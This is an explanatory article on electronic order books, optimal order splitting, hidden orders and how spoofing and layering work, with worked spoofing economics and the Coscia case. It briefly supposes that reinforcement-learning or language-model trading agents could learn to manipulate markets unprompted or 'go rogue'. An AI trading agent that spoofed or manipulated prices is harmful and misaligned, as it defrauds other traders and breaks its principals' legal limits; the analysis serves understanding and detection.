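# Trading algorithms, hidden orders and the detection of market manipulation

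## How does an electronic market work, and what does an order reveal?

Market manipulation is the deliberate distortion of a security's price, or of the supply and demand that other traders see for it. Most countries prohibit it. In the past, manipulators spread rumours, pooled their money to push up a stock or bought up most of a commodity. On an electronic exchange, a trader can also mislead others just by sending orders. Large investors have ordinary reasons to keep their plans quiet, and to outsiders their secrecy can look a little like manipulation. Programs now do most of the trading in some markets, and some programs learn their own tactics by trial and error, so they might learn to manipulate the market without being told to.

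### The order book

More than half of financial markets use a limit order book, according to *Limit order books*, a survey by Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010). The book is the exchange's list of unfilled orders to buy and sell, ranked by price and then usually by time of arrival. Each order has a price, a size and a time stamp. The exchange also sets the tick, the smallest allowed step between two prices.

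Here is an invented book for one share, with five price levels and a tick of one cent. (Nobody has an order at $10.01.)

| Price | Shares for sale | Shares wanted |
|---|---|---|
| $10.04 | 500 | |
| $10.03 | 300 | |
| $10.02 | 200 | |
| $10.00 | | 100, then 200 |
| $9.99 | | 400 |

The bid, *b* = $10.00, is the highest price any buyer offers, and the ask, *a* = $10.02, is the lowest price any seller accepts. The bid-ask spread is the gap between them, *a* − *b*, which here is two cents. The mid price is halfway between them, (*a* + *b*)/2, or $10.01. Depth is the quantity waiting at a price, so the depth at the bid is 300 shares.

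Two buyers have orders at $10.00, and the order for 100 shares arrived first. If somebody now sells 150 shares at once, the exchange fills the earlier order completely and gives the remaining 50 shares to the later buyer. This rule, called time priority, makes an early place in the queue valuable. *Simulating and analyzing order book data*, a 2013 study of such queues, found that traders are less likely to cancel orders with high priority.

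The exchange now receives three messages in turn. Ann sends a limit order, which waits at a stated price, to buy 100 shares at $10.01. Ben sends a market order, which trades at once at the best price available, to buy 400 shares. Ann then cancels her order.

| After | Bid | Ask | Spread | Mid price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10.00 | $10.02 | $0.02 | $10.010 |
| Ann's limit order | $10.01 | $10.02 | $0.01 | $10.015 |
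| Ben's market order | $10.01 | $10.03 | $0.02 | $10.020 |
| Ann's cancellation | $10.00 | $10.03 | $0.03 | $10.015 |

Ben's order takes the 200 shares at $10.02 and then 200 of the 300 at $10.03. Ben pays an average of $10.025 a share, half a cent more than the ask on the screen, because the purchase pushed the price up (traders call this market impact). Ann never traded, but Ann's order raised the mid price by half a cent when it arrived and lowered it by the same amount when it left, at no cost to Ann.

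Ann's order and Ben's differ less than the terms "limit order" and "market order" suggest. Gould and colleagues point out that the terms only describe whether an incoming order finds a match immediately. A buy order priced at or above the ask trades straight away, whatever its sender calls it. The trader has to weigh price against certainty, because a limit order may get a better price but may never trade, while a market order is certain to trade but gets a worse price by crossing the spread.

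Much trading happens outside open order books. *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), shows that order books' share of the value traded in FTSE 350 companies (the larger ones on the London market) fell from around 40% in 2019 to about 25% in early 2026. Auctions and dealers who trade directly with their clients handled much of the rest. But the FCA still considers order books central to how prices form, partly because other trading mechanisms use their prices. A distorted price in the order book could therefore affect trades made elsewhere.

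### Market makers, and why most orders never trade

Ben could buy at once only because sell orders were already waiting. Many such orders come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and to sell at the same time and profit from the spread. A market maker that buys 100 shares at $10.00 and sells them at $10.02 earns two dollars.

A market maker can lose money between buying shares and selling them. Suppose sellers keep arriving and it ends up with an inventory of 1,000 shares bought at $10.00. If the price drops to $9.95, the firm is down $50, as much as it earns from 25 successful round trips. Market makers therefore watch their inventory closely, and one with too many shares will usually lower its prices to attract buyers and discourage more sellers. A worse risk is adverse selection, which means that the people most eager to trade with a market maker may know something it doesn't.

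Both risks give market makers a reason to cancel orders constantly. Suppose good news raises the value of a share to $10.10. The first trader to buy from a sell order still posted at $10.02 gains eight cents a share at the expense of the order's owner. A limit order in effect gives everyone else an option to trade at its price, and its owner's only protection is to cancel it in time.

Traders therefore cancel most orders. *Equity Market Speed Relative to Order Placement*, a 2014 analysis by staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, counted 4.6 cancellations per trade among orders placed inside the spread and 9.8 among orders at the best prices. The ratio was 79 for orders further out but within half a percent of the best prices, and 117 for orders beyond that. This pattern makes sense, since the price usually changes before anyone trades against a distant order. The more recent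 *Fill Probabilities in a Limit Order Book with State-Dependent Stochastic Order Flows* (2024) found an even higher rate of cancellation, with traders cancelling about 99.9% of limit orders in each of four sampled weeks.

Traders cancel some orders for mechanical reasons. The SEC's *Trade to Order Volume Ratios* describes traders in exchange-traded products, funds whose value follows a basket of other securities. As prices in the basket move, these traders cancel their orders and replace them at new prices all day, whether or not the fund trades. *Survival Models for the Duration of Bid-Ask Spread Deviations* (2014) mentions programs that follow the current price and others that send orders to find hidden buyers and sellers.

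The market-making firm Citadel Securities argued in *Why Restricting Cancel Rates Can Increase Bid-Ask Spreads* (2021) that free cancellation benefits everyone, because firms that can update their prices quickly can quote tighter spreads. Citadel Securities has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the basic logic seems right. A firm that could not withdraw an outdated quote would want a wider spread to make up for the losses. Since market makers cancel orders to update their prices, a high cancellation rate is poor evidence of manipulation by itself.

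### What other traders learn from an order

Why should anyone care that Ben bought 400 shares? Because Ben might know something.

Take a share that will turn out to be worth either $10.10 or $9.90, with equal chances, and suppose that one trader in five knows which. The informed traders buy if the value is high and sell if it is low. The other four in five buy or sell at random. Out of every 100 orders, then, 60 will be purchases if the value is high (20 from informed traders and 40 from the rest) but only 40 if it is low. An outsider who sees one purchase should move from even odds to 60:40, and the share's expected value becomes

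0.6 × $10.10 + 0.4 × $9.90 = $10.02.

After a sale the same sum gives $9.98. A market maker who merely wants to break even must therefore ask $10.02 and bid $9.98. That is a spread of four cents with no profit and no running costs in it, just the information that an order carries. (Real markets are far messier, but this is the core of the matter.)

Traders can also learn from orders that have not yet traded. If a bid for 10,000 shares appears at $10.00, somebody evidently wants a lot of stock and may want more. The price is also unlikely to fall below $10.00 until sellers have filled the whole order. Another trader can use this by bidding $10.01, one tick higher. If the price rises, that trader profits, and if it doesn't, they can sell to the big buyer and lose a cent a share, provided the big order is still there. The big buyer then has to pay more or wait longer. Many programs summarize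 such signs in a single figure, order-book imbalance, which compares the volume at the highest buying price with the volume at the lowest selling price.

Sending a market order like Ben's just to create an impression is expensive, but a limit order costs its owner almost nothing if they cancel it before anyone trades with it. Other traders know this and presumably discount the visible orders, but they can't ignore them altogether as long as enough of those orders come from people who really want to trade.

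### Three kinds of trading program

In one of the more recent official estimates, Australia's market regulator, ASIC (2025), put algorithmic trading at about 85% of all trading in listed shares, 94% in futures on the main share index and 46% in three-year government bond futures. The estimate covers every sort of algorithm, and these differ a lot in how their behaviour is determined.

The simplest trading algorithm is a program with fixed rules. A market-making program, for example, might quote one tick either side of the mid price and stop buying once it holds 1,000 shares. Such a program can produce bad results, particularly when it interacts with other programs, but a person wrote each rule and someone else can read it.

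With reinforcement learning, the designer instead trains a program by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward. At each step the program receives a description of the situation, the state. For a trading program this might include the bid and ask, the depth at several price levels, its own inventory and the time left. It then picks an action, such as placing an order at a certain price, cancelling one or doing nothing. The market moves on, and the program receives a number, the reward, which is often the change in the value of its cash and shares, perhaps with a penalty for holding a large inventory. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy so as to increase the expected value of

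*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …,

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The designer of a trading program chooses the states, actions and reward, and the program learns its tactics through training. A reward based only on profit includes no penalty for dishonesty. The available actions also affect what the program can learn. In the simulated market of *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), for example, built-in rules remove quotes that are too old or too far from the mid price, and the default cancellation rule removes the quote furthest from the mid price. These rules make learning easier, but they leave a program less room to discover tactics that depend on exactly which order is cancelled and when.

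The newest kind of trading algorithm is the language-model agent, a large language model given a goal and tools, such as a trading account. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent takes in market information, stores experiences, reasons about a decision, trades and learns from the outcome. The goal is written in ordinary language, and any rules about how to pursue it can be too.

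People already use such agents with real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a 21-day run in which 3,505 accounts, each funded by a user and run by a language model, traded real cryptocurrency in a market of 12 joke coins. The system called the model 7.5 million times, or about one decision per account every 15 minutes, which is much slower than a market maker. In September 2026 the American broker Robinhood began to offer trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, as Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. Customers can cap what an agent trades and can require their approval for each transaction. Interactive Brokers customers can let a connected AI system submit orders without the customer approving each trade, according to Bulusu (2026) in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI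 trading interface*.

Professional trading desks may be slower to adopt AI agents. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders expect people to stay in the job for a while because agents might go rogue and human relationships are valuable.

### Hiding, misleading and pushing the price

Suppose Ann wants to buy 50,000 shares, far more than the small order book above contains. If she shows the whole order, others will raise their prices or buy ahead of it. So she sends orders for 500 shares at a time, or uses an order type that displays only part of its size. Both methods hide how much she really intends to buy, but every order that other traders can see is one she is willing to have filled.

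Ann could instead signal a false intention by posting a large order to sell at $10.04 that she plans to cancel before anyone can buy. If others take the order as a sign that the price is about to fall, they may lower their own asks, and Ann can buy from them more cheaply. This is spoofing, the practice of placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade, usually to mislead others about supply or demand.

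Or Ann might already own a contract that pays out if the share closes above $10.10, and buy aggressively in the last minutes of the day to get it there. These orders do trade, and Ann pays for every share. This is trade-based manipulation because Ann uses real purchases to move the price and profit from the move. An honest buyer of 50,000 shares also moves the price, but would much rather not. In a famous case, the brothers Nelson Bunker and William Herbert Hunt tried to corner the silver market through real purchases. At one stage they held rights to more than half of the world's deliverable silver, and the price rose from $11 an ounce in September 1979 to nearly $50 in January 1980 before it collapsed.

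These acts are easy to tell apart by definition but harder to distinguish in an exchange's records, which contain only orders, trades and cancellations. A spoofer's cancelled sell order can look exactly like a market maker's. They differ in what the trader intended when placing the order, and it isn't obvious what "intended" would mean for a policy learned through reinforcement learning.

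## Why and how do honest traders hide their orders?

Most traders who hide their intentions just want a decent price. Suppose a pension fund has to invest its members' new contributions and decides to buy 100,000 shares of a company it has no special knowledge about. Its purchases will push the price up, as Ben's did, so the last shares will cost more than the first.

Part of this market impact is mechanical, because the fund uses up the cheapest sell orders and then has to wait for new ones or pay more. The rest arises because other traders who notice the steady buying may suspect good news and ask a higher price, or may buy first and resell to the fund. Secrecy can reduce only this second part, and researchers disagree about how large it is.

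### Hiding in a crowd

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) introduced the classic model of secrecy in trading, which has three kinds of trader. Insiders, meaning anyone with private information however they got it, are represented by a single trader who knows a share's eventual value, *v*. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers see only the total of all orders and set the price equal to the share's expected value given that total, so they break even on average.

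In the version with a single round of trading, the insider orders *x* shares, the noise traders order *u*, and the price is

*p* = *p*₀ + λ(*x* + *u*),

where *p*₀ is the expected value before trading and λ is the price change per share ordered. The insider expects a profit of (*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*)*x*, which is largest at *x* = (*v* − *p*₀)/2λ. In other words, the insider buys until the price has moved halfway to the true value and then stops. The market makers anticipate this, and the only λ at which they break even is

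λ = *s*/2σ,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the share's value and σ that of the noise traders' orders.

If *s* is $1 and σ is 10,000 shares, λ is half a cent per 100 shares. An insider who knows that the share is worth $2 more than people expect buys 20,000 shares, moves the price up by $1 and makes $20,000 on average. If the noise traders trade twice as much, the insider buys 40,000 shares, still moves the price by $1 and makes $40,000. The insider's profit is proportional to the amount of noise trading, which provides what Kyle calls "camouflage".

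With many rounds of trading, the insider also spreads the orders out over time, because a big early purchase would raise the price of later ones. The private information then enters the price gradually. As the rounds get closer together, the price comes to reflect all of it by the end of trading.

The pension fund is a noise trader in this model. The market makers can't tell its orders from the insider's, so they charge it for the risk that it has inside information, even though it has none.

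### Splitting the order

Suppose each purchase costs an extra cent per share for every 10,000 shares in the order, and the price recovers completely before the next order. If the fund buys all 100,000 shares at once, it pays an extra ten cents per share, or 100,000 × $0.10 = $10,000. If it sends ten orders of 10,000 shares each, it pays an extra cent per share, or $1,000. In this example, the impact cost of an order grows with the square of its size, so splitting the order into ten equal parts cuts that cost to a tenth.

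Waiting has a price too. Take a $50 share with a daily standard deviation of $0.95, and let the fund send one slice immediately and the other nine at intervals of a tenth of a day. During the first interval it still has 90,000 shares to buy, during the second 80,000, and so on. The standard deviation of its total cost is

$0.95 × √0.1 × 10,000 × √(9² + 8² + … + 1²) ≈ $51,000.

So the fund saves $9,000 on average by accepting a gamble that could easily win or lose it $50,000. That looks like a poor bargain for someone who trades once. An institution that makes a hundred such purchases would save $900,000 on average, and if the gambles were independent, they would mostly cancel out, leaving a standard deviation of about $510,000.

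Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, worked out the best compromise between impact and risk. Their seller has *X* shares to sell by time *T*, which they divide into *N* intervals of length τ. The seller has *x*ₖ shares left after interval *k* and sells *n*ₖ = *x*ₖ₋₁ − *x*ₖ during it. (Buying works the same way with the signs reversed.)

Their model has two kinds of impact. Permanent impact lowers the price for the rest of the sale, by θ for each share sold:

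*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + σ√τ ξₖ − θ*n*ₖ.

Here σ is the share's volatility and ξₖ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Temporary impact affects only the current slice, for which the seller receives

*S*ₖ₋₁ − ε − η*n*ₖ/τ

per share. The constant ε covers fixed costs such as half the spread, and η measures how much it costs to sell fast.

The total cost is the difference between what the shares were worth at the start and what the seller gets for them. Adding up the slices gives its expected value *E* and its variance *V*:

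*E* = ½θ*X*² + ε*X* + (η/τ − ½θ) Σ*n*ₖ²

*V* = σ²τ Σ*x*ₖ²

The first two terms of *E* are the same for every schedule, so splitting the order doesn't reduce them. The sum of the squared slices is smallest when all the slices are equal, but the variance is smallest when the seller sells everything at once.

How much a seller dislikes risk is a matter of taste, which the model expresses as a number ρ. The seller minimizes *E* + ρ*V*. Setting the derivative with respect to each *x*ⱼ to zero gives

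(*x*ⱼ₋₁ − 2*x*ⱼ + *x*ⱼ₊₁)/τ² = κ²*x*ⱼ, where κ² ≈ ρσ²/η for short intervals.

The left side measures how sharply the path of holdings bends. With the conditions that the seller starts with *X* shares and ends with none, the solution is

*x*(*t*) = *X* · sinh(κ(*T* − *t*)) / sinh(κ*T*),

where sinh *y* = (*e*ʸ − *e*⁻ʸ)/2. If κ is close to zero, because the seller hardly minds risk or because fast trading is very expensive, the path is nearly a straight line. If κ is large, most of the selling happens early.

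Almgren and Chriss considered selling a million shares, priced at $50, over five days in a market where five million shares trade each day. With their values for impact and risk aversion, κ is about 0.6 per day, and the formulas give the following results.

| Plan | Shares sold on days 1 to 5 (thousands) | Expected cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1,000, 0, 0, 0, 0 | $2.56 million | $0 |
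| Optimal path | 458, 252, 142, 86, 62 | $0.91 million | $0.60 million |
| Equal slices | 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 | $0.66 million | $1.04 million |

(The zero in the first row is an artefact of the model, in which the seller gets rid of the first slice before the price can move.)

A seller who dislikes risk always does better to sell slightly faster at the start than in equal slices, because this reduces the variance noticeably and barely raises the expected cost. If past price changes don't help to predict future ones, the seller can also fix the whole schedule in advance, since nothing that happens along the way gives a reason to change it. This is convenient, but it also makes the selling more predictable.

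### The square-root law

In these examples impact is proportional to the size or speed of trading. Almgren and Chriss warned that this was doubtful for temporary impact, and the data suggest a different rule. If a trader splits a parent order of *Q* shares into many small ones, the price typically moves by about

*I* = *Y*σ√(*Q*/*V*)

by the time the last one trades, where σ is now the daily volatility, *V* is the number of shares traded per day and *Y* is a constant not far from 1. An order four times as large therefore moves the price only twice as much.

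The best evidence for the square-root law of price impact comes from Japan. For *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) had records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019, with identifiers that let them follow individual traders. They assumed that impact grows as a power of *Q* and estimated the exponent separately for each liquid stock, counting a stock twice if it appeared both before and after a change in the exchange's computer system. The average over 2,299 estimates was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Simulated data that obeyed the law exactly gave the same average and nearly the same spread, so the differences between stocks are probably mostly sampling error. For 1,293 individual traders, the average was 0.493.

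American data look similar, although they cover only one company. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) examines 178 days of trading in Apple shares and finds that a square-root curve fits the data much better than a straight line.

The square-root impact law doesn't include the time an order takes to execute, which is what surprises people most about it. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) compares two orders of the same size, one making up 0.1% of the market's trading while it lasts and the other 1%. The slower order takes ten times as long and moves the price about as much.

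If *Y* is 1 and the market trades five million shares a day, the pension fund's order for 100,000 shares moves a $50 share with a daily volatility of $0.95 by about 13 cents. The price follows the same square-root curve as the order fills, so the fund pays about nine cents extra per share on average, or $9,000. That is much closer to the $10,000 for a single order than to the $1,000 for ten slices. The fund still has to split the order, because the law describes orders that traders had already split, and one market order for 100,000 shares would probably run through many levels of the book. But once the slices are reasonably small, trading more slowly seems to add risk without saving much.

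The square-root law may not hold everywhere. In *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade*, Barone and Lillo (2026) studied Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes every trade and the account behind it. They found that no single square-root curve fitted the exchange's parent orders. For one large group of orders, impact grew roughly as order size to the power of 0.3.

The cause of the square-root law matters to anyone who hopes to save money by hiding orders. Better hiding should reduce impact if it arises because others detect a large order, but won't help much if it arises because a buyer has to find enough sellers to fill the order. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) tests this with Tokyo data by shuffling the traders' identities at random, which creates parent orders that nobody planned. These had the same impact as the real ones, which is hard to explain if impact depends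 on somebody detecting the plan.

*Diffusive in plain sight* (2026), by Bonart, derives the law differently, from the observation that price changes are nearly unpredictable whether or not a given investor takes part. Bouchaud and colleagues object that other traders would then have to recognize which anonymous trades belong together, which they find implausible. They lean towards a mechanical explanation but consider the matter unsettled. If the mechanical explanation is right, secrecy mainly protects a trader from people who trade against the order, and has less effect on ordinary impact.

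### Ways to hide

The simplest schedule, called TWAP (time-weighted average price), sends slices at regular intervals. Hyperliquid's built-in version sends one every 30 seconds and makes later slices bigger, up to three times the normal size, if earlier ones didn't trade in full. TWAP is easy to run and check, but it trades as much in a quiet hour as in a busy one, even though the same slice stands out more when the market is quiet.

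Other schedules follow the market's volume. If 15% of a day's trading usually happens in the first hour, the program does 15% of its buying then. This is a VWAP (volume-weighted average price) schedule, and it depends on a volume forecast that may be wrong. A program can instead buy a fixed share of the market's volume as it trades, say 5%, but then the fund doesn't know when the buying will finish.

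Regular slices are easy to spot. If there is a 5% chance of a trade for exactly 500 shares in any given second, the chance of five such trades spaced exactly 30 seconds apart is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. Anybody who sees the pattern can therefore be fairly sure that a program is producing it. To avoid this, many programs vary the size and timing of their slices at random. This moves the trader away from the best schedule, sometimes buying more than planned at a bad moment and sometimes waiting too long.

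Traders also vary their pace for other reasons. Barone and Lillo found that parent orders on Hyperliquid that didn't use the built-in schedule traded about 1.5 to 1.7 times faster than an even pace in the first tenth of their duration, slowed in the middle and sped up again at the end.

An iceberg order is a limit order that shows only part of its size. When the visible part has traded, the exchange displays the next part. Suppose Ann places an iceberg order to buy 5,000 shares at $10.00 and shows 500. While sellers fill those 500, other buyers bid for 1,000 shares at the same price. On many exchanges, Ann's next 500 shares go to the back of the queue, so sellers have to fill the other 1,000 first. If Ann had shown the whole order, all 5,000 shares would have kept their original place. Icebergs are common despite this disadvantage. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market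 Hypothesis* (2026) cites an estimate that they made up more than a quarter of the volume in the main futures contract on the S&P 500 share index on one day in June 2019.

Some exchanges also accept orders that are completely hidden. These usually rank behind every visible order at the same price, even those that arrived later. Orders further back are less likely to trade, as *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) notes for queues in general. A seller who would have sold to Ann may also never learn that she is there.

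Ann can also trade off the exchange in a dark pool, which doesn't display orders before they trade. Many dark pools match buyers and sellers at the mid price of the public order book. With a bid of $10.00 and an ask of $10.02, Ann would pay $10.01 and save a cent per share compared with buying at the ask. But a seller may not turn up in the pool all day, and by evening the price may have risen by much more than a cent. Traders who use a dark pool usually keep an order on the exchange as well, or go back there when time runs short.

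None of this hides the trades themselves for long, because most stock markets publish the price and size of each trade, including trades against hidden orders.

### Reading the traces

When a trader splits a large purchase, one buy order tends to follow another. Other traders can see this pattern in the public record without knowing anyone's name. They can also see a bid that reappears at the same size each time sellers fill it, which suggests an iceberg order.

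It is much harder to work out exactly which trades belong to the same parent order. The Apple study reconstructed parent orders from anonymous data, and those orders followed the square-root law. But *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) assigned public trades to imaginary traders at random and also got the square-root law. So reconstructed orders can follow the law without matching anybody's real orders. People who trade on such traces don't need a perfect reconstruction, because it's enough for them to know that somebody is probably still buying.

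*Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models what happens when other traders know that someone must sell, such as a hedge fund that has to repay its lenders. The other traders sell too, then buy back later at a lower price.

Suppose a share's price starts at $50.00, falls by one cent for every 10,000 shares sold and rises by one cent for every 10,000 bought. If no one else traded, the hedge fund would sell 100,000 shares at an average of $49.95. But suppose a second trader sells 50,000 shares first, at an average of $49.975, and brings the price down to $49.95. The fund then sells its shares at an average of $49.90 and lowers the price to $49.85. The second trader buys back 50,000 shares at an average of $49.875, and the price ends at $49.90.

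The second trader has made $5,000, and the fund has received $5,000 less than it would have if it had been the only seller. The price also fell five cents further than the fund's own sales required and then bounced back. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this overshooting. In their model, traders can profit from pushing a rival into a crisis, which can spread to other traders and markets. They conclude that a market is least able to absorb sales when somebody most needs to sell.

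The victim in that story need not know anything about the share's value, but Yang and Zhu (2020), in *Back-Running*, studied investors who do. They added to Kyle's model a back-runner, a trader who has done no research but gets a signal about the informed investor's first order once that order has traded. The back-runner uses the signal to guess what the investor knows and competes with the investor in the second round.

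If the back-runner's signal is accurate, the investor can't order in proportion to the information, as Kyle's insider does, because the back-runner could then work out the share's value from the order. So the investor adds a random amount to the first order, which gives up some profit in the first round to protect profit in the second. The random slices that investors use in practice have the same purpose. If the signal is poor, the investor doesn't add this randomness. A more accurate signal can even leave back-runners worse off and investors better off. Yang and Zhu also report, in the 2016 draft of their paper, that back-running slows the flow of information into prices.

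### Should markets allow concealment?

The best argument for concealment is that investors need to recover the cost of their research. If everyone could see an informed investor's orders immediately, few people would pay to find out what companies are worth, and prices would be less accurate in the long run. In Kyle's model, an insider earns nothing unless other trades hide the insider's orders. Even with that concealment, half of the insider's information reaches the price in the single-round version of the model.

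Hiding orders also protects traders who have no private information to exploit. If a pension fund had to announce its purchases in advance, other traders could buy first and push up the price, and the fund's members would bear the extra cost.

However, public prices depend on traders being willing to show their orders. A trader who posts a visible bid gives everyone else useful information and risks being outbid. Someone who trades in a dark pool at the mid price uses that information without contributing any. The more traders do this, the fewer visible orders the public price is based on.

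Hidden orders can mislead traders without anyone intending it, because the visible book shows fewer shares than are available. *Optimal Execution under Incomplete Information* (2024) points out that traders who ignore the hidden shares may choose worse strategies.

Secrecy may not always save money. Economists have long argued that a trader without private information might do better to announce an order in advance, which is called sunshine trading. If others believe that a buyer has no private information, they have less reason to raise their prices, and the notice gives them time to bring in shares to sell. The risk is that they use that time to buy shares before the buyer does.

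Traders rarely announce their orders in advance on ordinary exchanges, so Barone and Lillo's evidence from Hyperliquid is valuable. Anyone who uses the exchange's built-in tool to split an order on a clock schedule reveals the order's direction, total size and duration from the start. Barone and Lillo compared about 465,000 of these announced orders with 4.3 million that traders had split up themselves, in 201 markets between July 2025 and March 2026.

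Announced orders moved the price about nine basis points (hundredths of a percent) less while they were trading than hidden orders of similar size, speed and duration. Their lasting effect on the price was also about five basis points smaller. While announced orders were running, other traders placed more shares in the order book, especially on the side the announced order needed. Meanwhile, hidden orders in the same direction had higher costs, perhaps because the traders who still hid their orders were more likely to have private information.

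Nine basis points are $900 on a million-dollar order, though only about $8 on the typical one in the sample. The traders chose whether to announce, and those with valuable information presumably kept quiet. Their orders would have moved the price more in any case, so the comparison doesn't show that a hidden trader would have saved nine basis points by announcing. Theory also suggests that announcements should save more in markets where informed trading is a bigger problem, but Barone and Lillo found no such pattern across markets. Still, it seems that predatory traders don't always exploit those who announce their orders.

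I think the case for letting traders hide large orders is fairly strong. The case for allowing it across the whole market is weaker, because the public price is only meaningful if some traders show their orders.

A trader who can gain by announcing a real order might also gain by announcing a false one. Anyone who trades with the visible part of Ann's iceberg gets the trade they expected, then finds that she wants to trade more. A spoofer, by contrast, wants others to react to an order but hopes that nobody trades with it. Whether the order is illegal depends largely on that intention.

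## How does spoofing move a price, and when does it pay?

The small order book described earlier has buy orders for 300 shares at $10.00 and sell orders for 200 at $10.02. Ann wants to buy 100 shares. She can pay $10.02 and buy them at once, or bid $10.00 and wait behind the 300 shares already in the queue.

### One false order, step by step

Fox, Glosten and Guan (2022), in *Spoofing and its Regulation*, describe how a dishonest Ann would spoof. She posts the bid she wants filled, for 100 shares at $10.00. Then she offers to sell far more, say 2,000 shares, at $10.02. Other traders take the offer as bad news about the company, so some withdraw their bids and others hurry to sell before the price drops. One of them sells Ann her 100 shares, and she cancels the offer.

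Ann has saved $2 by buying at $10.00 instead of $10.02, and the quoted price did not have to move. She can then do the same in reverse, placing a small offer at $10.02 and a large false bid, and sell the shares for a $2 profit. According to Fox and colleagues, some spoofers make tens of millions of dollars a year by repeating such trades many times.

A stronger reaction moves the price itself. If the other buyers at $10.00 withdraw and market makers lower their asks to $10.01, Ann can buy from them directly for a cent less than before. Only her false offer is holding the price down, so the price will probably recover soon after she cancels it.

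Michael Coscia, an American futures trader convicted of spoofing in 2015, used programs that carried out both halves of this sequence. In one case they offered five copper contracts slightly above the market and placed much larger buy orders just below. Once the five contracts had sold, the programs cancelled the large orders and reversed the process to buy the contracts back at a lower price. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. The programs repeated it tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks in 2011 and made roughly $1.4 million.

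Other traders react mainly to the balance between the two sides of the book. Order-book imbalance expresses this as a number between −1 and 1:

ω = (*V*ᵇ − *V*ᵃ) / (*V*ᵇ + *V*ᵃ),

where *V*ᵇ is the number of shares wanted at the bid and *V*ᵃ the number for sale at the ask. Before Ann does anything, ω is (300 − 200)/500 = 0.2. With both of her orders in the book it is (400 − 2,200)/2,600 = −0.69, which suggests that there is far more to sell than anyone wants to buy.

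Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, cite a survey by the Dutch market regulator, the AFM, which found that trading algorithms use between 100 and 1,000 pieces of information and that imbalance is one of the key ones. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) mentions an abundant literature that uses imbalance to predict the side of the next trade or the direction of the next price move. The formula above leaves out orders behind the best prices, but broader versions, such as the one in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020), cover several price levels.

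Several other tactics are closely related to spoofing. In layering, the spoofer places several false orders at successive prices, which makes supply or demand seem to be building up. In quote stuffing, a trader floods the exchange with orders and cancellations to slow other traders down. In pinging, a trader sends very fast orders to detect a large investor who is about to trade. Scopino (2015) compares pinging to sonar in *The (Questionable) Legality of High-Speed “Pinging” and “Front Running”*.

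### What a tilted book does to a waiting order

Cartea and colleagues measured how trading in six large companies on Nasdaq in April 2023 changed with the imbalance. They called the book sell-heavy if ω was below −1/3, buy-heavy if it was above 1/3 and neutral in between. Market orders to sell Apple shares arrived about once every six seconds (0.179 per second) in a neutral book and more than once every two seconds (0.606 per second) in a sell-heavy book.

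The table compares a neutral book with a sell-heavy one for all six companies. The middle column shows the number of orders multiplied by their average size. The last column gives the chance that a buy order waiting at the bid trades within one second.

| Company | Market sell orders per second | Shares sold per second | Chance that a bid trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.179 → 0.606 | 18 → 39 | 15.0% → 22.0% |
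| Amazon | 0.167 → 0.456 | 18 → 28 | 12.3% → 17.7% |
| Cisco | 0.033 → 0.104 | 5 → 12 | 1.5% → 4.0% |
| Intel | 0.036 → 0.139 | 10 → 19 | 2.1% → 5.0% |
| Microsoft | 0.352 → 0.475 | 16 → 10 | 20.8% → 23.4% |
| Tesla | 0.635 → 0.750 | 35 → 19 | 26.6% → 31.4% |

The number of Apple sell orders more than triples, but shares sold only about double, because the average order shrinks from 103 shares to 64. Cartea and colleagues write that traders sell more in a sell-heavy book once order size is taken into account. Their figures support this for four of the companies, but Microsoft and Tesla orders shrink so much that traders sell fewer shares.

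For all six companies, a waiting bid was still more likely to trade. For Cisco and Intel the chance more than doubled, though from a very low level. For Microsoft and Tesla it rose by less than a fifth, so a spoofer would gain much less there.

These figures probably overstate what a false order can do. A book often becomes sell-heavy because bad news has arrived or because buyers have left, and either would help a waiting bid trade sooner. Ann's offer contains no news, and it shortens the queue ahead of her only if other buyers believe it and withdraw.

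The false offer may also trade. In a sell-heavy book, an order to sell Apple shares at the ask had a 10.5% chance of trading within a second and a 4.5% chance within half a second. Both figures were slightly lower than in a neutral book, because buyers hold back when they see so many shares for sale. Market buy orders arrived at a rate of 0.060 per second, compared with 0.176 in a neutral book.

Suppose Ann waits one second for her bid to trade and pays $10.02 if it doesn't. If the false offer raises the chance of a trade from 15% to 22%, as it did in Apple shares, it saves her 14 cents on average (7% of the $2 she saves when her bid trades). But if someone buys all 2,000 shares she offered and she has to buy them back for a cent more per share, she loses $20. A chance of roughly one in 140 that this happens cancels the gain.

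Ann can reduce the risk by cancelling sooner, or by making the false offer at $10.03, behind the 200 shares that other people are selling at $10.02. But then other traders have less time to react or less reason to. Spoofers therefore need to be fast, and their orders need to be large enough to attract attention but not so large that one accidental trade would ruin them.

### Why traders keep reacting

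Traders react to large orders even though some are false. Fox and colleagues note that, in empirical studies, traders respond to a large sell order as if bad news had arrived. A market maker that ignored every such order would keep buying from people who know the price is about to fall.

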